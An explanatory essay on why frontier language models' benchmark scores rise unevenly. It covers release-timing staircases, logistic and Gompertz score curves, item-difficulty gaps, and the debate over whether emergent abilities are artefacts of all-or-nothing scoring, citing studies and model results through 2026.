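# Why benchmark scores of frontier language models improve unevenly

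## What benchmark scores measure and how they have moved

Researchers and companies track the progress of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right. Most attention goes to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date. Their scores rise over the years, but unevenly. Scores on one test can stay near zero for a long time, climb steeply within months and then level off, while scores on another test of what looks like the same skill follow a different course.

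*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how a benchmark can be built to be hard for current models. It contains 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists in more than a hundred subjects, from category theory to the tendons of hummingbirds. About a quarter are multiple choice. The rest require a short exact answer, which another language model compares with the answer key. The organisers tried each question on leading models of the day and rejected it if the models could answer it, so low first scores were partly by design. The few correct answers were due in large part to luck, and Phan and colleagues warn against treating small changes near zero as progress. A score on a test like this reflects how well a model answers questions that earlier models got wrong, which is narrower than how much it knows.

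A model acquires its abilities in stages. In pretraining, it learns facts and habits of reasoning by predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training procedure makes well-graded behaviour more likely. A model's score also depends on how much computing it uses to answer. This inference compute is usually counted in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A model that may write more tokens can try more approaches to a hard problem. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by a company that tests models, reports that Anthropic's model of November 2026 wrote 275 million tokens in the company's set of tests, while the median for comparable models was 72.8 million.

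Some measures are not percentages. The research group METR devised the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

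### Why the chart is a staircase

A progress chart usually plots the best score to date against model release dates, so it rises in steps even when the underlying progress is steady. Suppose a laboratory's best internal model gains one point a week on some benchmark, and the company releases its latest version every 13 weeks. The public chart stays flat for 13 weeks and then rises by 13 points. If one release slips by nine weeks, the chart stays flat for 22 weeks and then rises by 22 points. A reader may well see a slowdown followed by a breakthrough, although the internal model improved at the same rate throughout.

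Competition between companies makes the steps more frequent, but a new model adds a step only if it beats the previous top score. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) compares their scores. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, the three models scored 31.1, 37.6 and 52.9 per cent in order of release, so each adds a step. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software problems, they scored 76.2, 80.9 and 80.0 per cent, which makes two steps. On Humanity's Last Exam they scored 37.5, 25.2 and 34.5 per cent. A chart of only these three models on that test would show one step and then a flat line, even though two more flagship models came out within a month. A flat stretch can therefore mean that no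 company released a model, or that the new models were better at something else.

### Two score histories

When Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, the best model on the full set was OpenAI's o1, at 8.0 per cent. The smaller o3-mini scored 13.4 per cent, but on the text-only questions. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50 per cent by the end of that year, but progress was slower. In December 2025 the highest score in Buntz's comparison was 41.0 per cent, for a version of Gemini 3 that thinks for longer, and in April 2026 Lee put the leader at 44.7. In the following months Claude Fable 5 reached 57.8 and Fable 5.1 reached 60.9, according to Anthropic's table as quoted by the software company Vellum. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic presented in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reached 74.2 per cent in November 2026.

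The rise from 8 to 74 in under two years compares scores from different test conditions. Fable 5.2 had tools, which typically means that it could search the web and run code, while the models of January 2025 worked from a plain prompt. Vellum lists earlier models both with and without tools, and tools added 4.1 points for Fable 5.1, 6.0 for Fable 5 and 7.0 for Claude Opus 5. If Fable 5.2 benefited about as much, it would score somewhere near 70 without tools, and most of the rise would remain. With tools, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0, so the latest gain is about 9 points. Comparing Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1's score without tools, 60.9, would overstate that gain as 13 points.

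FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems in advanced mathematics, with answers that a program can check. The research group Epoch AI assembled it with funding from OpenAI. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), one of the problem writers puts the score at the launch in late 2024 at 2 per cent and recalls a feeling that the test would stay hard for years. Weeks later OpenAI announced its model o3, and the score rose to 24 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

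In Epoch AI's own tests, models climbed towards 25 per cent during 2025, with no plateau at that level. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that by September 2025 the highest score in those tests was GPT-5's 24.83 per cent. o3 ranked fifth, behind GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Progress appears to stop for nine months only if GPT-5's score is compared with the 24 per cent that OpenAI itself measured for o3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's results and its own. OpenAI may have used stronger software around the model or more inference compute, and it ran a different subset of the problems, 180 compared with Epoch AI's 290.

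On 13 November 2025 Epoch AI increased FrontierMath's token budget tenfold, which let models read and write more while working on a problem. Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, scored 38 per cent, and the best result at the end of the year was 40.7 per cent. The second version of the benchmark, dated 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on the main set of this version, Tiers 1 to 3, and 88 per cent on Tier 4, the 43 hardest problems. By September the best FrontierMath score was 94 per cent, according to Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

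Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, had predicted 32 per cent for the end of 2026 and 97 per cent for 2030. Those forecasts date from August 2025 or soon after, and were more optimistic than most on the same panel. On another test, LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd predicted 23 per cent by the end of 2026, but models reached 53 per cent a year before that date. Forecasts are not always too low. In a survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse, 421 people predicted scores for the end of 2025. Their median for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, almost exactly right. They expected 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, where the actual score was 80.9, and 62 per cent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where it was 82. Timing may help explain the difference between the two groups, because many in the survey had just seen o3's result, while Todd's panel was forecasting in the middle of the apparent lull. The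 comparison is only suggestive, since the groups were made up of different people.

### What a straight line would mean

Todd gives two reasons for the miss. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is the same size on a logarithmic scale as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

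The choice of axes matters for more than forecasting, because calling progress uneven implies a comparison with even progress, and the axes determine what counts as even. The horizontal axis can show calendar time, training compute, or the logarithm of training compute. If training compute grows by a constant factor every year, a score that rises in a straight line against time also rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Plotted against compute itself, the same score rises more and more slowly and appears to show diminishing returns.

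The vertical axis offers at least as much choice. Going from 50 to 60 per cent and going from 89 to 99 per cent are both gains of ten points. Counted in errors, the first removes a fifth of them and the second removes ten elevenths. A third option is log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers.

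The first gain is worth 0.4 on this scale and the second 2.5. At low scores, log-odds agree roughly with Todd's rule of doubling (going from 2 to 4 per cent adds 0.71, and going from 10 to 20 per cent adds 0.81). A score above 50 per cent cannot double, but its gains can still be measured in log-odds, and going from 80 to 90 per cent also adds 0.81. The argument for preferring log-odds is based on the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates ability to expected score.

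Progress on FrontierMath in 2026 slowed sharply when measured in points but only mildly when measured in log-odds. The best score rose by about 8 points a month from the end of 2025 to June, and by a little over 2 a month from June to September. In log-odds, the pace fell from about 0.4 a month to about 0.3, and models eliminated more than half of their remaining errors in the second period. (The earlier pace is less certain because it includes the switch to the corrected problems.) METR's chart of time horizons has a logarithmic vertical axis, as Lee points out, so a straight line on it means exponential growth. On a linear axis, the same data would curve sharply upwards.

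### Jumps, plateaus and divergence

Some irregularities are too large to result from how the chart is drawn. A jump is a rise from one leading model to the next that is much larger than usual. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent in November 2026 on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.1 had scored 27.6 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 29.8 per cent.

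A plateau is a period when new models keep coming out but the best score hardly changes. The standard example is MMLU, an older test with questions on subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on it in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023. According to Lee, every frontier model from 2024 on scored between 88 and 93 per cent, a range narrow enough that the differences could be noise.

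Two benchmarks diverge when the same models' gains or rankings differ between them. Fable 5.2 scored 37 points higher than Fable 5.1 on RoboDojo but only 14 points higher on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test. Fable 5.2 also beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 8.7 points on FrontierSWE v2 but trailed it by 2.5 points on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows.

### Three things that can change

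Any of these patterns may result from a change in the model, the measurement or the set of tests. Most readers assume the first, that a company has trained a more capable model.

A model's score can change because the measurement changed, even if the model did not. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a grading fault in one Tier 4 problem and a wording mistake in another. It regraded some old answers, re-ran the misworded problem and adjusted the scores of several models, none of which had been retrained. Token budgets, tools and prompts are also part of the measurement. Often the model and the measurement change together. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro raised the Tier 4 record from 19 to 31 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. A few months later *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported 48 per cent for a Google system that ran with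 no token limit, whereas Epoch AI's standard test allows a million tokens per problem. Some of that 17-point increase may be due to the lack of a limit.

The set of tests changes as people retire old benchmarks and write new ones. Lee notes that AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU, and Epoch AI added Tier 4 after models did better than expected on the first three tiers. An average over current tests can therefore fall even while every model improves. Composite indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index try to solve this problem, among others.

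FrontierMath's rise from 40.7 per cent in December 2025 to 87 per cent in June 2026 involved new models, corrected problems, and Epoch AI's removal of a few problems from the set. The two scores alone don't show how much each change contributed. Measuring that requires running the old models on the new version, as Epoch AI did with some recent models when it raised the token budget.

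## Why steady gains in ability trace an S-shaped score curve

A model's score will rise unevenly even if its ability grows at a constant rate and the problems, grading and token budget all stay fixed, because some gains in ability bring more new problems within reach than others.

In the simplest case, a model solves every item whose difficulty is below its ability and fails every harder one, so its score is the share of items below its ability. When ability grows by one step, the score rises by the share of items within that step, which could be a third of the test (33 points) or none of it. If a test has a few very easy items, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones, steady gains in ability therefore produce an S-shaped curve, with the score rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

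Real models may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by giving the model a chance of success at each level of difficulty. The score is the average of these chances over all the items. This smooths the corners of the curve, but the score still rises steeply as the model's ability passes the difficulty levels where the items are concentrated.

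### The logistic formula

A common way to write the S-curve is the one that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use to place many benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, x is zero and the score is 50 per cent. Researchers sometimes call this curve a link function, but in statistics the link function is the inverse, which turns a score back into log-odds.

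The slope, α, reflects how similar the items are in difficulty. If the model solves every item below its ability and none above it, half of the items must lie within 1.1/α units of D for the formula to hold. Doubling the slope halves that distance. The score rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the benchmark's useful range, as ability rises by 4.4/α units. If ability rises steadily, the score therefore takes half as long to cross this range on a benchmark with a slope of 2 as on one with a slope of 1.

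Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, applies the same S-shaped curve to single questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates that changing a question's difficulty shifts its curve sideways, while changing its discrimination makes the curve steeper or gentler. The slope of a benchmark's score curve therefore depends on both how widely its questions vary in difficulty and how gradually each question's curve rises.

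Rearranging the formula gives ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D). If the formula holds, equal gains in ability produce equal gains in log-odds on a given benchmark, which makes log-odds an attractive vertical axis. The formula does not fix the size of a unit of ability, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the scores unchanged.

On many tests the score cannot fall to 0 or reach 100. A longer version adds a guessing floor g and a ceiling c:

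score = g + (c − g) · σ(α(C − D))

With four answer options, random guessing gives g = 0.25. The Open LLM Leaderboard tasks in *Quantifying construct validity* have between 2 and 19 options, so their floors range from 50 per cent down to about 5 per cent. If 5 per cent of the items have a wrong answer key, c is at most about 0.95. On a four-option test with that ceiling, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 60 per cent, halfway between floor and ceiling. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) removes the floor by computing (score − g) / (1 − g), which turns a score of 40 per cent on a four-option test into 20 per cent.

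### Constant progress on two invented tests

The table shows one model's scores on two tests as its ability C rises by one unit a year, from −4 to +4. The single-peak test has difficulty 0 and slope 1. The two-cluster test has half of its items at difficulty −3 and half at +3, all with slope 2, so its score is ½σ(2(C + 3)) + ½σ(2(C − 3)).

| Ability | Single-peak score (%) | Gain in the year (points) | Two-cluster score (%) | Gain in the year (points) |
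|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8 | – | 6.0 | – |
| −3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 25.0 | 19.0 |
| −2 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 44.0 | 19.0 |
| −1 | 26.9 | 15.0 | 49.1 | 5.1 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 50.0 | 0.9 |
| +1 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 50.9 | 0.9 |
| +2 | 88.1 | 15.0 | 56.0 | 5.1 |
| +3 | 95.3 | 7.2 | 75.0 | 19.0 |
| +4 | 98.2 | 2.9 | 94.0 | 19.0 |

On the single-peak test, the yearly gain ranges from 3 to 23 points. Someone who saw only the scores would probably report a slow start, a breakthrough around the fourth year and a plateau at the end. Likewise, a competitor that is always one year ahead leads by 3 points at first, 23 in the middle and 3 at the end, although the difference in ability stays the same.

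On the two-cluster test, the score rises by 38 points as ability goes from −4 to −2, by less than 2 points from −1 to +1, and by another 38 points from +2 to +4. In the flat range, the model solves nearly all of the easy items and almost none of the hard ones. A plateau followed by a jump can therefore come from the test alone.

Switching to log-odds doesn't help here, because the conversion straightens a single S and this curve consists of two. The log-odds rise by only 0.07 from −1 to +1, compared with 2.5 from −4 to −2. A more careful reading of the score can't recover much either. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that, in item response theory, an item adds most to the precision of an ability estimate when its difficulty is close to that ability, and this test has no items near zero. If the test had 100 questions, two years of progress would add about two correct answers.

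### Gaps in real benchmarks

Sun and colleagues looked for gaps in item difficulty in 25 widely used benchmarks. For most of the benchmarks, they ran 12 models of very different strength, estimated each item's difficulty from the results, and rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. In eight benchmarks, the largest gap between neighbouring items covered at least a tenth of the range. On AIME24 and AIME25, two sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, the five largest gaps together covered about half the range.

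AIME's large gaps are mostly due to its small number of items. If 30 difficulties were scattered uniformly at random, the five largest gaps would still cover roughly 45 per cent of the range. HumanEval, a programming test, is better evidence of real clustering. Random scatter of its 164 items would leave about 13 per cent of the range in the five largest gaps, but Sun and colleagues measured 42 per cent. The effect of a gap also depends on where it lies. A gap between two large groups of items produces a plateau, while one near the end of the range, with a single very hard item beyond it, hardly affects the score.

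They also prove that if a model improves only within a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between items, then in the worst case no number of repeated runs will reveal the improvement. A general rise in ability is easier to detect, because it also raises the chance of success on the items at either edge of the gap.

### Evidence from training compute

Nobody can observe ability directly, so most studies of the curve plot scores against the logarithm of training compute. This works if ability grows roughly linearly with that logarithm, as Ho and colleagues found for their own estimates of ability.

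An early study, Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), fitted logistic curves to scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) later fitted an S-curve with a floor term to MMLU scores, using the models' text-prediction error in place of compute.

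The largest body of evidence comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They combined existing results for about 5,000 models with results for 2,400 more that they tested. Most were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and many were modified versions of the same few originals. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They call this the capability boundary and fitted it with an S-shaped logistic curve, estimating the curve's floor and ceiling from the data. At 10^24 operations of pretraining compute, the boundary was 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and 42 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

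The researchers fitted curves to the models of one period and checked them against the next. If a curve is right, 98 per cent of the new models should fall below it. The logistic curve came closest to that share, though not by much. It missed by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible rising curve, 2.8 for a staircase with no assumed shape, and 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. This result concerns the best models at each level of compute. Among the original models, before any further training, a model trained with more compute quite often scored lower than one trained with less.

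On an older version of the leaderboard, extra compute brought little or no gain by the third of four periods, except on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data. Among frontier models, scores on two mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME exam, showed no pattern of improvement with compute, but scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, showed a clear one.

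The flat top of the S-curve may account for some of this, but in mathematics another possible cause is the training done after pretraining, which the compute figures leave out. For models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the estimated boundary on MATH Level 5 rose from 3 to 94 per cent between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU that depends more on knowledge than MATH does, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Small models became far better at competition mathematics without growing, so pretraining compute is a poor measure of ability on that test.

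### One trend on two scales

Fogelson and colleagues compare how the same progress appears on a bounded scale, such as a percentage, and on an unbounded one, such as the time horizon. They borrow a simple setup in which a task consists of n independent steps and the language model must get every step right. If the chance of error on each step is ε, the chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)^n.

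Suppose a new model halves the error rate per step from 1 per cent to 0.5. The longest task it can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to 138. Its success rate rises from 90 to 95 per cent on 10-step tasks, from 37 to 61 per cent on 100-step tasks, and from almost zero to 0.7 per cent on 1,000-step tasks. The score on a benchmark of 100-step tasks would therefore rise by 24 points, while the score on one of 1,000-step tasks would barely change. Each further halving doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time, but success rates have less room to rise as they approach 100 per cent.

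They also prove a general result about two developers whose computing budgets both grow exponentially, one faster than the other. On any measure that has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows, the difference between the developers' scores eventually shrinks toward zero, however far apart their budgets become. On an unbounded measure, the difference may persist or widen. So when the leaders on a benchmark bunch together near the top, their abilities have not necessarily converged.

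### Lopsided curves

The logistic curve is symmetrical, and some real curves are not. Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They found that a formula with only two adjustable numbers, A and b, described the scores well:

−ln(score) = A / F^b, where F is training compute.

This is a Gompertz curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, an S whose steepest point comes at 37 per cent instead of 50. The score rises abruptly at first and then approaches the top slowly. Over equal steps in the logarithm of compute, it can run 0.1, 6.6, 36.8, 69.2, 87.3, 95.1 and 98.2 per cent. The predictions missed by 2.0 points on average for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used for fitting. Fogelson and colleagues derive the same curve by assuming that a model must produce every token of an answer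 correctly and that its error per token falls as a power of compute. They also treat errors on different tokens as independent, which is a considerable simplification.

The best-fitting curve varies between datasets. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted several curves to the best score over time. A logistic curve fitted best for MMLU, levelling off at 94 per cent, and for GPQA Diamond, levelling off at 92 per cent. For HumanEval, the best fit was a Gompertz curve with an impossible limit of 104 per cent, which suggests that scores from a short period only loosely determine a curve's upper limit. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent fitted their data as well as a logistic curve. Evenly spread, all-or-nothing items would produce such a line.

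The evidence therefore supports flat ends and a steep middle much better than it supports any particular formula. The worked examples depend only on the flat ends, though the exact yearly gains would differ on another curve.

### Difficulty for people and for models

The argument assumes that items can be ordered from easy to hard for a model, and human difficulty is an unreliable guide to that order. Claude Fable 5 did as well on Tier 4 of FrontierMath as on the three easier tiers, though its score should have dropped clearly if human difficulty predicted model difficulty. A problem may be hard for people because it requires obscure knowledge that a model has.

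Researchers therefore estimate difficulty from the models' own results, as Sun and colleagues did. This risks circular reasoning, because an item counts as hard when models fail it, and its difficulty is then used to explain why they fail. Estimated difficulty helps explain scores only if the ranking of items also holds for new models or agrees with something other than scores. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 tasks that each draw on several kinds of thinking, offers some evidence of such agreement. In nearly every model tested, the number of tokens used per task grew roughly exponentially with estimated difficulty. Many of the tasks were still too hard for the strongest model, so the shape of the rest of the score curve depends on how widely those tasks vary in difficulty and where they cluster.

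### Why the flat start predicts so little

In practice, the early part of an S-curve contains too little information to fit the curve and predict later scores. Suppose two tests have 300 items each, one with difficulty 4 and slope 1, the other with difficulty 2 and slope 2. A model with ability −1 gets about two items right on the first test and one on the second. At ability 0, it gets about five right on both. These results are too similar to distinguish the tests, yet at ability 2 the model scores 12 per cent on the first and 50 per cent on the second.

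The ceiling is just as hard to estimate from low scores. When scores are low and there is no guessing floor, the score is approximately c · e^(α(C − D)), so halving the ceiling c has the same effect as raising the difficulty D by 0.69/α. Early scores could therefore be nearly the same on a sound but difficult test as on an easier test with half of its items broken.

Researchers who fit these curves have repeatedly run into this problem. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because such scores vary too much. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which fits S-curves to success rates during reinforcement learning, obtained stable results only after discarding the earliest part of training, usually the first 1,500 hours of processor time. Ho and colleagues report that Owen also found forecasting especially hard before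 the steep part of the curve. They suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for the same reason, since few models had yet scored well on them.

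## Whether sudden jumps lie in the model or in the scoring rule

Scores can stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply for reasons other than the spread of difficulty among the items. The model may have gained a skill suddenly, or it may have been improving all along while the scoring rule gave no credit for nearly correct answers. Researchers have debated these two explanations since 2022, usually under the name "emergent abilities".

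*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, with size measured mainly by training compute. The score stays at the level of random guessing up to some amount of compute and then climbs well above it, so nobody could have predicted the climb by extrapolating from smaller models.

The evidence in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" came from models that are now several generations old. On a set of short arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much compute to show a similar rise. On MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models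 trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. These thresholds depended on the model as well as the task. Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, though larger, did not.

Wei and colleagues already suspected the scoring, because a rule requiring an exact match can make gradual improvement look sudden. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they also measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct text (lower is better). Among small models, the loss fell as size increased, even where the scores stayed flat. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because similar jumps appeared on tasks where the model only has to pick an answer from a list.

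### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into an argument. Its first premise is that a model's chance of getting a single token right improves smoothly with size. Their example is a power law, loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The chance of a correct token is then p = e^(−loss). The second premise is that the test counts an answer only if all of its L tokens are correct. If errors are independent, as in the earlier example of a task with many steps, the chance of a fully correct answer is

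score = p^L.

Smooth growth in p can therefore produce a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. Assuming independence is again a simplification, but the resulting curves resemble the published jumps. The arithmetic for a ten-step answer is as follows.

| Accuracy per step (%) | Correct steps out of ten, on average | Fully correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
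| 90 | 9.0 | 34.9 |
| 95 | 9.5 | 59.9 |
| 99 | 9.9 | 90.4 |

Raising accuracy per step from 50 to 80 per cent adds less than 11 points to the score for full answers, while raising it from 95 to 99 per cent adds more than 30. A reader who saw only the last column would miss most of the early progress.

The same formula limits how much the scoring rule can explain. Since the score on an answer of L tokens equals e^(−L × loss), raising it from 10 to 90 per cent requires the loss per token to fall by a factor of about 22, however long the answer is. For a ten-token answer, accuracy per token must rise from about 79 to 99 per cent. If the loss follows a power law in model size, the score on a longer answer rises at a larger model size, but no more steeply on a logarithmic axis.

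A large jump between two successive models implies a substantial improvement even under all-or-nothing scoring. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the RoboDojo score from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent. If each task there were a chain of ten independent steps with no partial credit, accuracy per step would have risen only from 88 to 96 per cent, but that would still have removed about two thirds of the errors per step.

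### Removing jumps and creating them

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four versions of GPT-3, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to change, add or delete to reach the right answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

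Scores started flat partly because the test had too few questions. A model with 30 per cent accuracy per digit gets a five-digit answer fully right about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions it will most likely score zero, but on 10,000 it should get about 24 right. When the researchers generated more questions, every model scored above chance, even when graded by exact match.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at where jumps occur in BIG-Bench. Of its 39 metrics, at most 5 showed signs of a jump, and two accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases in a hand-labelled list. These two were exact match and a metric that gives a point only if the correct option gets the highest probability. This concentration would mean less if most tasks used these two metrics anyway. The researchers partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and jumps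 did not appear under the other metrics. For LaMDA, they also rescored tasks that had shown jumps, using the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model assigns to the options and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest).

The researchers also ran the opposite test, trying to produce jumps in image recognition, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. A family of small networks improved smoothly at reading handwritten digits. When the researchers gave credit only if a network read every image in a set of up to five correctly, the same networks appeared to acquire the ability abruptly. Setting a cut-off on the permitted error produced a similar apparent jump in networks that compress and rebuild photographs.

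A scoring rule can therefore create a jump on its own, but it may not explain every jump in the literature. Schaeffer and colleagues state that language models may still have emergent abilities. Some reported jumps could also be due to chance, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and combining them with about 40 metrics and 10 model families gives tens of thousands of curves to pick from.

### When partial credit misleads

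Smoother metrics also have problems. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) gives the example of adding 10 and 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so token edit distance gives them the same score, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. A smooth rise in the number of correct digits therefore may not reflect progress towards learning to add.

All-or-nothing scoring may also reflect what a user needs. A software fix that crashes the program is worth little, even if 95 per cent of its lines are right. If only complete answers are useful, usefulness does jump, and the argument shows only that measuring accuracy per step could have predicted the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on what people want, and they know of no study on whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind.

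The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a binary metric but grows steadily under a finer one. Wei and colleagues' definition does not settle this, because applying it requires deciding whether a model that gets one sum in 400 right already has the ability to add.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

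Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against the pretraining loss (the average loss on the training text). Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam test called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Scores on these four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

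The researchers checked whether the scoring rule caused the turning point on MMLU and C-Eval. They replaced accuracy with the probability that a model gives to the correct option, which can rise gradually, and the turning point remained. The Brier score improved before that point, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models had learned anything about the questions.

A model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model puts 70 per cent on option A and 10 per cent on each of the other three, whatever the question. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four options, its average Brier score is 1.02. A model that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75, which is better because lower scores are better. A smooth Brier curve like those for LaMDA is therefore good evidence of gradual learning only where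 the score is better than that from equal probabilities on every option.

In the study by Du and colleagues, scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. They therefore found a point at which improvement starts, which is a weaker finding than a sudden jump from chance to mastery. The 2.2 figure is specific to their models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits text into tokens.

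Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a different kind of jump by training the same model many times, changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the parameters' starting values. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models of each size on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that handled the longer sums and a group that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

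Suppose that successful training runs score 90 per cent and failed runs score 0, and that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The average score rises evenly from 9 to 81 per cent. But researchers usually train only one model per size, so a chart of their results contains only zeros and 90s. More often than not, the chart shows a single jump from 0 to 90. Otherwise, it usually goes up and down.

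Zhao and colleagues found that runs still split into successes and failures when they measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, a continuous quantity, so exact-match scoring did not cause the split. Successful runs also appeared suddenly as networks grew, at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when only the width varied, though most runs at that size still failed.

The researchers got a similar result on MMLU with a working language model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10 per cent, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25 per cent or more. With over 20 per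 cent, all the runs scored around chance or better.

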